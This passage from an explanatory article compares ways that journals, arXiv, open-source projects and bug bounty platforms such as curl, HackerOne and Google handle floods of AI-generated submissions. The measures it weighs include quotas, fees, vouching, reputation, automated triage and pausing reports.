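When everyone has more papers, the journal has to raise the fee to keep the workload the same. The model caps the value of a paper, so the fee eventually exceeds what the more sensitive authors would pay to submit even a perfect one. With 12 papers each, half of the authors have stopped submitting. As the number of papers grows further, the two methods produce almost the same quality, but those authors still submit nothing. Without that cap, they would still submit an occasional exceptional paper.

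A quota also requires less self-knowledge than a fee. To decide whether a fee is worth paying, an author has to estimate her chance of acceptance, and researchers are bad at this. Lawford cites a survey at a computer science conference where the median author expected a 70% chance, while only about 25% of papers were accepted. To use a quota well, an author only has to know which of her papers is best. Authors seem to be good at that. In another study Lawford cites, authors' rankings of their own papers at a machine-learning conference predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

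Many people who run a chatbot over other people's code can't tell which results are better, so a quota would reduce the number of submissions without raising the share of good ones. A quota also doesn't limit how many people submit. *California Management Review* found its existing caps insufficient and added a submission fee in September 2026.

### How a quota counts people

In the model, each author gets two slots, but a platform assigns slots by account, so someone with five accounts gets ten. Extra accounts don't reduce what someone pays under a per-submission fee.

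A quota would be harder to evade at HackerOne, where each person may verify only one profile, but it would shut out the same people as the identity check. With personhood credentials, a platform could count people without learning their names, if enough people had the credentials.

### Vouching and track records

arXiv already makes new accounts hard to use in another way. An author who is new to a field generally needs an endorsement from someone established there. The endorser vouches that the newcomer belongs in the field and doesn't certify the paper. Somebody who wants five accounts then needs five endorsements, and an endorser who supports a spammer may lose the right to endorse.

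Some open-source projects use Vouch, a tool by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, to keep a list of people who may propose changes to their code. A maintainer adds newcomers after a short introduction. Projects can also block people and use one another's lists. A maintainer can read an introduction in a minute, while reviewing an unwanted change might take an hour. But chatbots write good introductions, so the list is more useful for removing people than for choosing them.

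Vouching systems don't require a passport or bank card, but they shut out strangers. If an unknown author in Niger emails an established scientist to ask for an endorsement, the scientist gains little by agreeing and risks their own reputation if the paper is bad, so ignoring the request is safer. Open-source maintainers do have a reason to vouch for strangers, who might become contributors.

Vouching would work badly for curl. Stenberg has written that most of the project's reports come from first-time reporters, often under a pseudonym. If the team accepted reports only from people it knew, it would turn away most of its reporters. It might learn of some of the flaws they found only later, through other channels, or never.

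HackerOne uses researchers' track records to set priorities. Its software sends each report to an analyst based on severity, the skills needed and the researcher's history. Lee says this history helps the company distinguish trusted researchers from new accounts that only run automated tools. Since October, its clients have also had more control over who may submit and how much. GitHub went further and split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Private bounties are normally open only to invited researchers.

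A platform that relies on people's track records has to let newcomers build one. It could allow each new account only one report awaiting review at a time. This would stop a single person from sending fifty worthless reports in a week, but it would do little about a thousand people who send one each.

Platforms can also put reputations at stake by publishing what they reject. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes rejected papers. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,385 people who had recently taken part in such conferences. About 72% thought that releasing rejected papers with their authors' names could deter AI slop, but only 27% wanted conferences to release all rejected papers.

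Respondents' main worry was that later reviewers would hold an earlier rejection against a paper, and about 30% said they sometimes avoided fully open conferences. Those who stay away probably include careful authors, since a spammer with an invented name has no reputation to lose. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether publication deters anyone. curl published incoming reports for about a year and promised to ban and ridicule people who sent slop, but the share of reports it confirmed still fell below 5%.

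The researchers also asked whether conferences should keep out terrible papers or keep more good ones if they couldn't do both. About 45% chose keeping out terrible papers, and about 40% chose keeping more good ones.

### Letting software sort

Automatic sorting avoids many of these exclusions, because a sender needs no money, document or friends to reach the queue. HackerOne's AI agents now process nearly half of its reports and leave the harder ones to people. According to Lee, the company introduced them to one group of programs at a time, and only after they had proved more accurate than its baseline. Agents handle about 70% of reports at HackenProof, another bug bounty platform.

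HackerOne now reviews reports faster, partly because it added analysts. In October it triaged about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier and validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts but gives no error rate for either. If a platform received 10,000 reports a month and its agents closed half of them, a 2% error rate would mean 100 wrong closures, and some of those reports might describe serious flaws. Human analysts would also make mistakes, perhaps more.

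A researcher who disagrees can comment on the closed report, which sends it back to a person. But an AI agent that submits reports can comment on every closure. If senders contested 10% of the automatic closures, people would have to read 55% of all reports, and if senders contested every closure, people would have to read them all.

Where researchers have published error rates, software has done much better at some kinds of judgment than others. Anthropic's scan of curl is a useful example because the curl team checked every finding. Of the 45 findings the scanner classed as vulnerabilities, 41 (91%) described real problems, but the team accepted only five as vulnerabilities. In an earlier scan, Anthropic's Mythos model labeled five findings as confirmed vulnerabilities, and the team accepted one.

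A sorter that removed only false reports would therefore have cut Anthropic's November batch from 45 to 41. *Certification under Cheap Generation* generalizes this point with a model of journals, in which a check for errors catches flawed work but passes work that is correct but unimportant. Apart from some adjustments, the value of sorting by importance relative to checking for errors is the number of unimportant submissions divided by the number of flawed ones. That ratio was 36 to 4 in the November batch. It was about 1 to 1 for curl's ordinary reports earlier in 2026, because roughly 43% described minor bugs and a similar share described no bug.

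Papers are harder to check than code. The same article cites a journal founded by AI agents, where referees that read only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of 16 corrected versions. If half of all drafts were flawed, this filter would raise the share of sound papers only from 50% to 55%, and it would reject most of the sound ones. An agent can check a security report by running the code to see whether the attack works, and HackerOne is developing agents that do this.

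A less ambitious approach is to ban authors for specific, provable errors. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence that nobody checked the AI's work, such as references to papers that don't exist. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted it could be enforced at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Software can easily check whether a reference exists, which should help, but authors can use the same software to remove fake references before submitting.

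Better sorting can also attract more submissions. Senders are no longer deterred by a long wait, and after a quick rejection they can have an agent rewrite the report and try again. If the sorter wrongly passed a bad report 1% of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But accurate sorting gives people less reason to send bad work, because it is rarely accepted. *Certification under Cheap Generation* cites a 2026 study by Bergstrom and Gross, which found a feedback loop between submission volume and review accuracy. If reviewers are too busy to judge well, weak papers have a better chance of acceptance, so more of them arrive and the reviewers get busier.

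Automatic sorting works better with a limit on repeated attempts, such as a quota or a rule that bans people after several bad reports.

### Closing the door

Google decided that sorting reports wouldn't be enough. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, which covers software such as the programming language Go. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

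Google published no confirmed rate, so its reports may not have been much worse than curl's. Even after curl's confirmed rate recovered, about 85% of its reports weren't vulnerabilities, and a company that pays only for vulnerabilities could fairly call most of them invalid. Stenberg considered a similar mix high quality because he also wanted reports of ordinary bugs.

The closure has exceptions. Google's cloud bounty may still accept reports about some of the affected code, and researchers can apply to a program that pays for security improvements to Google's open-source projects. Paying for fixes instead of bug reports requires more work from senders, but reviewers still have to check the fixes. Anthropic's scanner suggested patches for many of the problems it found in curl. Stenberg found that a few were almost exactly right, but most problems still took human effort to fix.

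Ending a reward deters people who send junk for money. Unlike a fee, it doesn't have to be collected and doesn't exclude people who can't pay. But it takes income from people who find real flaws. curl's average reward of about $1,150 was worth more than five months' average income in a lower-middle-income country, and about nine days' in a high-income one. Researchers in poorer countries may have to look for bugs elsewhere, while well-paid engineers can keep reporting flaws for the credit.

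curl also closed completely for a while. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation, Stenberg wrote when the month ended. He recalled no complaints and knew of one report that someone had emailed to him anyway, which he ignored. No company bought a support contract to keep access.

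He called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while and expected to repeat it. But closing for a month only postpones the reports, and he warned that many might arrive together in August, with more duplicates than usual. He also couldn't yet tell whether attackers had benefited.

On 15 September, six weeks after curl reopened, an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If someone without a support contract had found the flaw in early July and followed the rules, curl wouldn't have heard about it for a month.
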